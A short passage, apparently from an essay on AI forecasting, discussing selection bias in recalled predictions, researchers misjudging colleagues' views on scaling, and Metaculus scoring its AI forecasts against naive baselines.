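Carlini's admission has the same problem. Many other researchers gave similar talks in 2019 and have not gone back to check what they said. Steinhardt acknowledges that people who publish numerical forecasts may be those who already expect to do well.

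Memories of what "everyone" used to think are also unreliable. Even at the time, language researchers in 2022 misjudged their own colleagues' views on scaling by 30 percentage points. Claims that the whole field dismissed language models, or believed in them, deserve a lot of suspicion.

The best protection against selective examples is to score every forecast from a source, including the boring ones. Metaculus did this for all the AI questions on its site and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive guesses. Although Metaculus was grading its own work, the result helps balance the stories about failed predictions. Almost none of the scored questions from before 2022 were about which approach would lead, so nobody has a proper track record of predicting that.
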